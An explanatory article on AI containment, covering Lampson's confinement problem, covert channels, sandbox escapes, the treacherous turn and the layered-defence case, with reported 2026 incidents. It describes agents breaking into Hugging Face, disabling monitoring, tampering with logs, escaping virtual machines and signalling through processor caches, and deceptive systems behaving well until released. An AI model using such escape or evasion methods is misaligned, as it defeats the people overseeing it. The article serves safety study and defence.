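# Can containment restrict what advanced AI systems learn and connect to?

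## What containment means and what it restricts

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can learn, reach and influence by controlling its surroundings and training data. Some writers call it boxing or confinement. Containment is supposed to work whether or not the system behaves well.

Containment was mostly a theoretical subject for a long time, because AI systems produced text and people decided what to do with it. Developers now build agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can carry out tasks with many steps, such as running commands, editing files and filling in forms on websites. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without a live internet connection, according to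 Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. People hold roughly three views on how far such measures can go. Some think a capable enough system will escape any containment. Others think layers of barriers work well enough for limited purposes, as they do elsewhere in computer security. A third group thinks containment is feasible but expects competition to make companies and governments abandon it.

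### Containment, alignment and supervision

Alignment is the attempt to shape what a system wants, or at least what it tends to do. Containment instead limits what the system could do if it tried. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses this division in its own engineering. According to its *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, training and written instructions affect only what an agent tends to do, because models are probabilistic, while the environment sets the hard limit. If a password never enters the environment where the agent runs, no careless user, outside attacker or strange route to the model's goal can cause the agent to send it anywhere.

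Containment, such as denying an agent a network connection, is also different from supervision, such as requiring it to ask a person before each command. OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses both. According to *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, technical boundaries define what the agent can do on its own, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask before going past them.

Containment matters most while nobody yet knows whether alignment has worked. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with at least human-level ability in all areas. Developers would learn about such a system's abilities and motives mainly by testing it, but a system that can find new security flaws might be dangerous to test, so the tests need to run inside a container. They give the container two jobs,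 which are to stop the system from tampering with its environment and to keep the researchers' observations trustworthy. Cutting the computer off from every network isn't enough for the second job, because a system on it could still falsify its own logs.

### Learning, reach and speech

A developer can restrict what a system learns, what it can reach and what it can tell people.

Most of what a model knows comes from its training data, and a developer can remove chosen material, such as text on dangerous pathogens, before training starts. The system continues to learn afterwards through search and any memory it keeps between sessions. OpenAI now restricts search during training by giving its models a large store of saved web pages instead of the live web. These controls have to come early because containing a finished model does not remove what it has already learned.

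An AI system's reach is the set of files, networks, tools and other AI systems it can connect to, and it has grown quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and six supported a protocol for communication between agents.

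Containment can also limit what a system tells people. Babcock and colleagues worried that a clever system might persuade or trick its operator into letting it out. Above some level of intelligence, they would not let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations, and at a higher level they would handle even its log files and performance figures with great care. Pictures are no safer than words, since an image can hide a message. The strictest arrangement they discuss limits the system to answering a small number of multiple-choice questions.

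None of these restrictions substitutes for another. An air-gapped machine whose operator chats with it all day is tightly limited in what it can reach but hardly limited in what it can say. A coding agent with its network switched off may still have learned from much of the public web during training. A claim that a system is contained is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the barrier restricts.

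### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the core of this problem for ordinary programs, half a century before there were AI agents to contain. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote and owns, such as a payroll calculator. The program needs the data to do its work, but the customer needs to make sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can detect bad calculations from the wrong answers, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

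Lampson first requires that the program keep no memory from one use to the next, since otherwise it could store the customer's data and hand them over when its owner next called. He then adds a rule he calls total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. This would be enough to confine it, but is quite impractical because programs depend on the operating system for ordinary things like reading a file. He therefore relaxes the rule to let a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program; otherwise, the called program must be confined too. The same rule applies to every program that a confined program calls, except the operating system, which nobody can confine and the customer has to trust.

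Whether the operating system deserves the trust depends on how many ways it leaves for information to leak. Some leaks use storage, such as a temporary file or even the fact that a file is in use. Others use channels that have to exist, such as the bill for the service, because the owner must get a copy. A program could encode a message in the amount billed. Restricting the form of the bill limits the message to a few bits or tens of bits, but ten bits can still identify one of 1,024 messages agreed in advance.

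Information can also travel through what Lampson called covert channels, which are paths that nobody designed to carry it. His example is the load on a shared computer. One program alternates between working hard and idling, and a second program on the same machine can detect the pattern because its own work slows down and speeds up. Similarly, two neighbours who are forbidden to speak could communicate through a shared water pipe if one turned the shower on and off in an agreed rhythm while the other watched the kitchen tap weaken and recover. Someone who read all their post and listened to all their calls would not find the messages.

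Noise does not close such a channel. As long as the program has any effect on the shared resource, it can use error-correcting codes to send a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly. Lampson proposes that the operating system slow the program down or add pointless disk activity until the load shows only a pattern the customer has specified. This may waste a lot of computing capacity. If the customer can tolerate some leakage, limiting its rate wastes less. A limit is useful because secrets differ so much in size. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in a little over two minutes, while a gigabyte of files would take about 250 years.

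The harder part is finding the channels. A defender has to list them all and block each one, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His concern still applies. When OpenAI set its own agents to look for weaknesses in its research environment in 2026, they managed to pass messages between isolated environments through a processor's cache, a small fast memory, by affecting how long data took to load. This closely resembles the channel Lampson described in 1973, which used the load on a shared computer. The result shows that the channel existed, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent would look for it unprompted, because the researchers had asked for the attempt. In most of these tests, they also either steered the agents towards possible channels or supplied the method, according to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*,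 an Israeli news report.

Lampson set out to stop a program from leaking data to the program's owner. An AI agent widens this problem because it may also send commands to other machines, and the responses may change what it does next.

### The vocabulary of isolation

A sandbox is an environment in which a program runs with limited access to files, networks and other programs. For agents, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving each component its own explicit limits, with no access to passwords or keys unless someone grants it. It adds that a sandbox is effective only if all of the program's relevant actions pass through it. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, found the word also applied to simulators and to trials supervised by a regulator, neither of which has to confine anything.

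A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, which software keeps separate from the physical machine it runs on. Anthropic ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent. An air gap means that a computer has no network connection to the outside world.

Egress is traffic that leaves a restricted environment. Operators commonly control it with an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or actions a system may use. An entry can permit more than its author intended, because it opens every function the destination offers. For that reason, Anthropic now treats each entry as a grant of capability.

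A zero-day is a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about or have no fix for. Sandboxes and virtual machines are software, so they may contain zero-days. OpenAI's agents found some in its research environment, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

### From a sealed machine to the open internet

Containment varies in strictness, and the strictest form is an air-gapped machine that may only answer yes or no, which limits each answer to one bit. Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by the burden they put on developers: light measures are about as burdensome as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably compromise performance or ease of development, and heavy ones severely hinder the work. Restricting a system to multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to release it, but this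 is a heavy measure because it makes the system much harder to study and leaves it of little use.

OpenAI's training environment for its most advanced models is looser than an air gap. The models have browsers, coding tools and the store of saved pages, and may communicate only with authorised agents. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* explains that running and monitoring the experiments requires certain outside connections. A real air gap would be expensive at this scale. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said it would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and questioned whether the added security would justify that.

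Agents that people use at work and at home run under limits, most of which the user can widen. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in its working folder and run routine commands there, but it can't use the network until the user enables it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine that can access only the folders its user has chosen. The ChatGPT desktop app has a full-access mode in which the agent can edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval, though OpenAI warns of data loss and leaks. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* compares the arrangement to a power of attorney.

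The least restricted agents act on live websites with little or no interruption. Staufer and colleagues ranked Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, among the most autonomous agents in their index and found no documented sandbox for it. They found documented sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation for nine of the 30 agents in the index. They relied on public information and did not test the products, so some of the other 21 may have barriers that their makers have not disclosed.

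In late 2026, an ordinary agent works somewhere between the middle of the scale and the open end. The better-documented coding tools have a boundary by default, which the user can usually change. Models in training may face tighter limits than the products made from them. OpenAI's offline policy applies to its training environment and doesn't affect customers' browsing. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's stated reason is that internal models may still be partway through alignment and that researchers deliberately put them under adversarial conditions.

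### Two standards of success

People who argue about whether containment works often judge it by different standards, and sometimes one person uses two. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called for systems with "limits we can test, and actions we can always contain" in an October 2026 essay quoted in *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026). Testable limits are an ordinary engineering goal, but promising that actions can always be contained goes much further.

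Under the demanding standard, a container succeeds only if it holds a system permanently, however capable the system is. Lampson had something like this in mind when he sought rules under which no program could leak information. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that would stay secure even if the system inside proved significantly more intelligent than its developers had expected. Because a single escape counts as failure, no number of years without one can prove that a container meets this standard.

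The modest standard is that a container holds a given system for a given time at an acceptable risk. Anthropic reasons this way when it grants that some risk will always remain and tries to limit the "blast radius", the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. In April 2026 it judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release. It also expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate once defenders have hardened critical systems, so under this standard the verdict can change without any change in the model's ability. Singh and colleagues include leftover risk in their definition of a sandbox, and they hold that a claim about safety in use can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on.

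Much of the dispute arises because people use evidence about one standard to argue about the other. A proof that no container can hold every possible system doesn't settle whether a particular container will hold this year's model until next year. Even if it does, that is poor evidence that it would hold a far more capable successor. The modest standard is easier to meet, but someone has to know roughly what the system can do before choosing the container, and developers learn this by running tests that already require a container.

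## The case that a capable AI cannot be contained

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called confining a superhuman intelligence "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who agreed that such machines would be a threat but thought people could confine them with physical barriers or built-in rules and use their results safely.

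Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with limited data access to the outside, held by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One day for the jailers would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This prisoner has only an ordinary human mind running fast. Vinge expected a mind that differed from ours in kind as well as speed to be further beyond us, much as a dog's mind would not reach human insight by running for a thousand years.

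In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reported a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain such confinement. He cited Vinge, the philosopher David Chalmers, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI in role-playing trials and talked some of his human gatekeepers into releasing him. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also regards intelligence as impossible to control. A few prominent names are weak evidence of a consensus, so the view has to be judged on its four main arguments.

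### The defender has to close every path

1. To hold a system, its builders must close every path out, while the system needs only one.
2. A mind more able than its builders will find paths that they missed.
3. Therefore a system sufficiently more able than its builders will get out.

The imbalance between defender and attacker is familiar from ordinary computer security and already applies to present systems. Lampson's difficulty in finding every covert channel is one example. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy describes how an AI could send hidden signals in Morse code by controlling a processor's cooling fan. OpenAI's agents did something similar with a processor's cache when researchers asked them to.

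The claim that a more able mind *will* find a missed path is much stronger, and it assumes something like superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. In chess, for example, anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player could play just as well. Builders who can't predict what a system will try can't be sure they have blocked it.

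This premise is the one to dispute, because even unpredictable moves have to obey the rules. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but can be certain that a bishop will stay on its diagonals. Greater ability helps a system find a way out if one exists, but doesn't help if there is none. Vinge's side can reply that chess has a complete rulebook, while nobody has a complete list of what a real computer and its staff can do. The disagreement is therefore about whether builders can make a container simple enough to know every way out of it.

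Vinge's house analogy also has a weakness, because the jailers control how fast the prisoner thinks. Chalmers points out that people can run a simulated world more slowly. Even at full speed, the prisoner learns about the jailers only as fast as they answer, and waits 2,700 years for a reply that takes them a day.

### A useful system has to affect somebody

Chalmers took up confinement while considering an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems designs a more capable one. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, describes his proposal that simulated worlds are the safest route to very capable AI. People would create the systems inside a virtual world and allow "no red pills", a reference to the pill that takes people out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*. He developed the proposal in an article the next year and concluded that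 a truly leakproof version was "impossible, or at least pointless".

1. People build an AI system to get something from it, so something has to reach them, even if they only watch.
2. Whatever reaches them can influence what they do, including whether they let the system out.
3. Therefore a system that is of any use cannot be completely sealed.

This is why he uses two adjectives. Information crosses the boundary as soon as somebody observes the world. A world that nobody observed might stay sealed, but there would be no reason to run it.

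Humans also control whether a contained system gets out. Chalmers expects the builders to keep some means of giving the systems more access, since many of the benefits depend on it. A system that can talk to its builders therefore only has to persuade them, and it could point to the diseases it would cure and the people who will die while they hesitate. Chalmers thinks this would be straightforward for a system as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. The system might not even need to talk to them. If it had read human texts, it could model the people watching it and act in ways that would make them let it out.

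Chalmers therefore adds the requirement that information not leak *in*. The builders should not communicate with the systems or give them information about humans, and the simulated world should contain as few hints as possible that anybody designed it. Present-day language models already fail to meet this requirement because developers train them on human writing. Chalmers thinks that even if builders met the requirement, a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

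Even a system far short of superintelligence cannot be completely sealed if it is to be useful. Lampson's payroll program, for example, had to send its owner a bill. But a leak allows an escape only if the system can use it to bring about its own release, and a critic can deny that a very narrow channel is enough. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* finds systems confined to answering questions "not particularly safe", because people remain open to manipulation and may come to depend on the answers, but strictly safer than general AIs. Chalmers also treats leakage as a matter of degree in *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators. Discussing whether our own world might be a simulation, he supposes that very intelligent simulators could leave worlds running unobserved, collect statistics at the end, and face little danger.

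### What Chalmers recommends instead

Chalmers still thinks the ideal of containment is worth approximating in the early stages, when systems are around human level or somewhat above it. Avoiding red pills and communication should give people at least an initial period to observe the systems without handing them control of our world. He admits the method isn't foolproof, but considers it almost certainly safer than building AI in robot bodies.

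If observers find that the systems have undesirable properties, people can leave them in isolation, slow their clock, and work on different systems in other virtual worlds. Chalmers is reluctant to switch them off because he thinks that would amount to genocide if they were conscious. If the systems seem helpful and safe, people can remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later letting the systems physically affect our world and access their own code.

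The computer that hosts a virtual world limits how fast and capable the AI systems inside it can be, and simulating a whole physical world in detail would take enormous processing power. A simpler design gives the world basic physics and runs the systems' minds separately, but then the systems can't easily study or improve themselves. Chalmers thinks this may be good, because people could examine early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

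He also proposes precautions besides containment. He would prefer the first such systems to be emulations or enhancements of human minds. Failing that, he wants developers to give AI systems values friendly to humans and an aversion to creating successors.

### Good behaviour in confinement proves little

Chalmers's plan relies on people being able to tell when a system is safe to release. The argument against this goes as follows:

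1. Developers decide whether to release a system by watching how it behaves in confinement.
2. A system that wants to leave, and knows that people are watching, will behave well until it is out.
3. Therefore developers will see good behaviour from safe and dangerous systems alike.

AI safety writers use the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system changes course. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) models the best confinement he could assemble from known ideas and considers it a useful additional measure against some treacherous systems.

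How much developers can learn from testing a system depends on how well a deceptive system can hide, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is deceptive. A safe system would pass all their tests 99% of the time, and a skilful deceiver would pass them all 95% of the time. If the system passes every test, the chance that it is deceptive falls only to 9.6%, so the developers have learned almost nothing. If a deceptive system would pass them all just 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance to about 1%. Babcock and colleagues also warned that a system could tamper with its own logs, so the test record itself may be false.

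The system has to recognise that it is in a test, have some reason to hide, and hide competently. It could do all of this without being superintelligent and while being worse than humans at many other things, so this argument could apply well before Vinge's does.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses instrumental convergence to explain why a system would want to leave. This is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue self-preservation and resources because these are useful for almost any goal. Haider also cites a simulation by Carey (2018), in which a system that was supposed to follow shutdown commands might ignore them if its reward did not properly favour obedience. This is some evidence that systems can resist control without anyone intending it, but not that they would wait for a chance to do so.

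A critic could raise two objections. First, developers may have evidence beyond behaviour. Chalmers himself wanted them to examine a system's internal processing across many different environments, and if they could read its intentions there, behaving well would not hide them. Second, the system might not realise that anyone is watching, and Chalmers's rule against hints is meant to keep it from finding out. But he doubted that the rule would work against a superintelligence, which might plan for an exit merely because its world could have designers.

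### One failure may be too many

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, put the failures of narrow AI systems on the same moderate level as failures in computer security, but regard failures of general AI as fundamentally different. In security, a company that suffers a break-in usually repairs the damage and carries on. The last argument says that this may not be possible with a highly capable AI:

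1. A container with any fixed chance of failure will fail eventually if people use it often enough.
2. With a sufficiently capable system, a single failure could be irreversible.
3. Therefore even a low failure rate is too high over time.

If a container fails once in every 1,000 uses on average, and each use is independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63% in 1,000 uses and over 99.99% in 10,000. Turchin concludes that people should use a boxed system only a limited number of times. This advice is outdated, and he seems to agree. In the discussion thread *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?*, he writes that most of the ideas in his model are unlikely to work now that many instances are running and anyone can download and run the trained parameters of open-weight models.

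The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a constant failure rate. If the chance of failure were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk would never exceed 2%, however long containment continued. Whether the rate falls depends on whether defenders improve their containers faster than developers improve the systems inside. Under the modest standard, someone who needs to contain a system only for six months of testing can accept an annual failure rate that would be intolerable over a century.

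Accumulating risk is already a problem with present systems, but irreversible harm mostly isn't, as far as anyone has seen. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was serious, but people could still investigate and strengthen their barriers afterwards. The irreversibility premise therefore holds only for a system that could cause permanent harm before anyone stopped it. Such a system may not need to be superintelligent, but it would need to be able to do considerably more than escape.

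### How much the word "cannot" covers

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, places the burden of proof on those who believe highly capable machines can be controlled. He writes that safety researchers assume they can solve this problem, but that nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it is solvable. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human existence is at stake.

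In the same paper, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on the danger of giving up too soon. Yudkowsky was writing about AI with benign goals, but his point also applies to boxes. Calling something impossible makes a claim about every method anyone will ever think of, and one working method would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes two meanings of "impossible". It can mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that", which he says is how he had always used it. Vinge and Chalmers also argue for impossibility in the second sense. Their arguments are good reasons for doubt, but they don't rule out that somebody will find a way. Yampolskiy wants mathematical proof, and the best-known attempt at one draws on computability theory.

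Haider judges containment by a demanding standard, "complete control", which means fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that this is unattainable and recommends imperfect containment and risk management. Yampolskiy also focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that a program that only plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable and that some control may be possible in certain situations, but he describes limits on a system's capabilities, including restricted environments, as temporary measures at best.

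### Yampolskiy's attempts to build a better container

Yampolskiy has nevertheless tried to make temporary containment last longer. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) proposes a stricter protocol that "might delay" harm while letting people benefit from a superintelligence. It allows only what he calls safe questions, which humans could answer themselves given enough time. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, each of which would take about three years to develop. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer requires only one bit, and a wrong answer would delay the cure by about three years. A group of experts would check each question in advance, and only unintelligent programs that could not release the AI would interact with it directly.

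This is a serious answer to the argument from output, because it accepts that the AI must produce some output and keeps that output as small as possible. But few important questions seem to have two equally likely answers that humans could check unaided, and after a run of good answers the experts would be tempted to allow slightly longer answers.

Yampolskiy's later work covers more ordinary systems. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) offered guidelines for sandboxing software that could hold programs of any level of intelligence, even if they attacked it from inside. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) aimed to make superintelligence safe "under all conceivable adversarial conditions", including a war that humanity would have to win. That goal is odd given that Yampolskiy had argued a year earlier that complete safety was out of reach. He more often argues that lasting confinement is unlikely,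 but that a better container could give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

Chalmers called the 2011 analysis excellent but questioned Yampolskiy's view that people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. He thought it was probably inevitable that somebody would build an unconfined AI more intelligent than humans, and he preferred that the first one be benign.

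## The case for containment as layered engineering

Most defenders of containment don't claim that it could hold a superintelligence. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, agree with Vinge that confinement is no long-term solution. They want to use it to develop systems that would eventually not need it. Such a system would learn and pursue what humans value. It would also be corrigible, meaning it would help its creators find and fix its faults, or at least not resist them. Experience with software suggests that developers won't get this right on the first try, so they need somewhere safe to test their early attempts.

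### A place to run dangerous tests

A system can break out of a test without being hostile. Babcock and colleagues imagined a very capable system whose only goal was a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in Mario games that let them run their own code on the console, which is enough to set the score to its maximum. The system might do the same, then find more bugs that gave it access to the server running the game, where even higher scores were possible. It would then have gained twice from breaking out, and if it discovered the internet, it might start raising the scores in other games of Mario.

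They set six requirements for a container in which developers could test such a system:

- It allows only the inputs and outputs that the developers intended. This rules out an internet connection, but also radio interference, deleted files that remain on a disk, and information saved from an earlier test.
- It keeps the system from controlling its own logs, so that a programmer who inspects it sees the computation that really took place.
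- It supports tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong. The system must not be able to remove them or study them in detail.
- It makes tests repeatable, so that the same inputs produce the same behaviour.
- It lets developers return the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It prevents experiments on the same hardware from signalling to one another.

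Most of these requirements protect the experiment at least as much as the outside world. The concern about false logs is now realistic, though it may have seemed far-fetched in 2016. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits after recent incidents found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, though Babcock and colleagues thought developers could build a suitable container mostly from existing parts. Testing a container is also dangerous, because the agent might escape during the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute now addresses this danger by putting one sandbox inside another. Its SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out, runs each inner sandbox in a hardened virtual machine, so an agent can escape the inner sandbox without reaching real infrastructure.

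This works only if the agent can't get through the outer barrier, and researchers can't simply remove the agent's ability to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) points out that an agent is useful partly because it notices which tools and resources its environment offers, and that the same awareness helps it escape.

### Barriers of different kinds

For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found a critical flaw reported within the previous two years in every major sandbox or virtual machine they checked. New flaws were appearing fast enough to suggest that many more remained. The researchers saw no reason to think any of these products would ever contain a system smarter than humans.

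The case for containment relies on defence in depth, which puts several barriers in series so that the system has to break one before it can probe the next. The barriers should also be of different kinds. A developer might combine an air gap, a programming language that prevents certain errors, an operating-system sandbox and a virtual machine. Running one virtual machine inside another would probably add less protection, because the two tend to have similar weaknesses.

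Defence in depth also gives developers a chance to notice an attack in progress. An inner barrier that fails can still help if breaking it sets off an alarm, because developers can then shut the system down before it gets through the outer one. The alarms should sit in the outer layers, where the system has more trouble finding them. But if there are too many false alarms, developers may ignore the alarms or switch them off.

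Babcock and colleagues also recommend hiding information about the container from the system. Security engineers are usually wary of relying on secrecy, but researchers control everything a contained system learns, so they have a better chance of keeping a secret from it. This advice conflicts with the long-term goal of teaching a system what people value, because information about people's preferences is also useful for manipulating them. Like Chalmers's rule against hints, the advice is hard to follow with models trained on the public web, which includes plenty of material on computer security.

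### Turchin's nuclear power plant

Turchin borrows his model of containment from nuclear safety. A power plant keeps its chain reaction at a steady level rather than trying to control an unlimited one. It has several safeguards that work in different ways, so one can fail without disabling the others. Turchin sorts more than 50 ideas for containing an AI system into four similar levels.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI system | Purpose |
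|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe design | Fuel and reactor physics that limit the reaction | Goals and architecture that make the system stop or accept correction | Make accidents rarer and smaller |
| 2. Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger emergency rods | Limits on self-improvement, and automatic shutdown at warning signs | Stop a dangerous change while the system is still weak |
| 3. Isolation | A concrete building around the reactor | No network access, narrow outputs, or a simulated world | Keep a dangerous system from affecting the outside world |
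| 4. Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways of stopping a system that has escaped | Limit the harm after an escape |

Turchin relies mainly on the second level. A system that isn't yet superintelligent would have to improve itself and hide the improvement from its operators, and these aims conflict. For example, if it built a model of itself to test changes, it would more than double its use of computing power, which the operators could detect. It also couldn't hide its thoughts before deciding to hide them, so a monitor might catch the decision. The monitor might have as little as a millisecond to do this, and it would need to read the system's reasoning. Turchin acknowledged in 2021 that the inner workings of most neural networks were opaque.

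He expects much less from isolation. He thinks that if people need it, they have probably failed already, and he gives a box roughly a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. For this level, he suggested, among other things, giving the system an old, static copy of the internet, much like the saved web pages OpenAI now uses in training. The fourth level, the most speculative, includes planting data around the world that would shut down an escaped AI if it read them.

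The first level is mostly alignment, so Turchin's hopes for the whole structure depend on more than containment. He also limits them to systems of around human level. He supposes that a system can be useful but still unable to break its container, and suggests that such a system might be about as capable as ten people working together. He expects a system more capable than 1,000 people to defeat most of the defences. He calls the ten-person figure intuitive, and nobody has a good way to measure either level.

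Nuclear history gives some support to the idea of levels. Turchin notes that Chernobyl had no containment building and that its emergency rods briefly increased the reaction they were supposed to stop. At Fukushima, the pools of spent fuel were inside the reactor building, so the meltdown affected them too. Both accidents were still far less severe than a full nuclear explosion, and he credits this mainly to safe design.

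The analogy to nuclear reactors is weakest here, because the physics of reactor fuel limits how bad an explosion can get, and nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. Unlike a reactor, an AI system might also look for gaps in its own containment.

### Escapes have particular causes

Security engineers in 2026 have made a more practical case for containment. They argue that a capable model can get past a barrier only through a particular software flaw, an overly broad permission, or a person who lets it out. People can find and fix these weaknesses, or design a system without them.

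Much of what happened in 2026 fits this description. The Coalition for Secure AI reviewed several incidents and found that in most of them the agent used network access that people had given it deliberately or left open by mistake, rather than escaping from a sandbox. The Stack, a technology news site, describes the July breach at OpenAI similarly, saying that engineers were strengthening the sandbox while a vulnerable bridge across its perimeter got too little attention. In August, panellists at an Institute for Security and Technology webinar agreed that infrastructure and institutions, not the models, are to blame for sandbox escapes.

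Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a more direct test. A researcher at the security firm asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of the virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. He counts three escapes, although in the first the model crashed the host computer before completing the attack. The first two attacks used flaws that other people had already disclosed or fixed, but the fixes had not reached his machine. He updated the software after each of them. The third attack also used several zero-days.

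He then tried Firecracker, a virtual machine system designed to give an attacker as little as possible to exploit. The model crashed the computer again but did not get out. This was one researcher's informal trial, and he thought the model might have escaped with more time. Still, the model's results varied with the software, as one would expect if escapes depend on particular flaws. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote "It won't work" about using an ordinary virtual machine to hold an agent.

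Defenders can use capable models too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in its code and then fixed 271 of them in a single release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* draws the hopeful conclusion that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to worry about the whole program. Models reduce that advantage by making flaws easier to find. Mozilla also says it has not seen a flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

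Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that this favours defenders if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. The Trail of Bits test shows how important that condition is. Every new feature can add flaws, even if their number may be finite at any moment, and Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand. We also can't infer from Mozilla's experience with one model what a much more capable model would find.

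Designing flaws out avoids some of this race. Abdollahi and colleagues propose giving each agent's virtual machine a partner that handles all its input and output, while the hardware keeps both separate from the host computer. The agent then doesn't interact directly with the host's software, which is a common escape route. They have built a prototype on a development board, and users would have to trust the hardware and its lowest layer of software instead of the host's software. Other engineers try to prove mathematically that isolation software meets its specification.

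These safeguards help only if developers adopt them. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist whose group has also designed stronger sandboxes, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that getting companies to use the available safeguards is a key challenge.

The engineers' argument is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically leads to escape, but it doesn't refute Vinge's claim that a much more capable mind would find paths its builders had missed. If human mistakes usually cause breaches, better isolation software won't be enough, because people will also make mistakes when they set it up.

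### The arithmetic of layers

A simple example with invented numbers shows why engineers like layers. Suppose that a system has to get through three barriers and that each barrier fails once in every 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000,000 attempts:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Three mediocre barriers are therefore 10,000 times better than one. But small risks add up here too, and over a million independent attempts the chance of at least one failure is:

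1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A developer that ran 3,000 agent sessions a day would reach a million in less than a year. Most sessions would not involve an escape attempt, but at that scale even rare behaviour would happen many times.

Now suppose the three barriers share a flaw, such as a bug in software they all depend on, that defeats them all at once in one attempt out of 1,000. The combined failure rate rises from one in a million to slightly more than one in 1,000. Over a million attempts, the developer should expect about 1,000 failures, all but about one of them from the shared flaw. Adding a fourth barrier with the same flaw would prevent only about one of those failures, while halving the rate of the shared flaw would prevent about 500.

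The layers are still worth having. With the shared flaw included, three barriers are about 11 times better than one, rather than 10,000 times better. Alarms can add further protection. If operators have a 50% chance of noticing each of the first two breaches in time to shut the system down, they will stop three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise get through the barriers one by one. They have no such chance to stop an attack that uses a flaw to open all three at once.

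Turchin similarly calculates that four independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10,000 attempts. He later calculates that 30 measures that each fail 90% of the time would have a total failure rate of about 4%. This second result should make readers suspicious, because it implies that measures that each work only 10% of the time can form a container that works 96% of the time.

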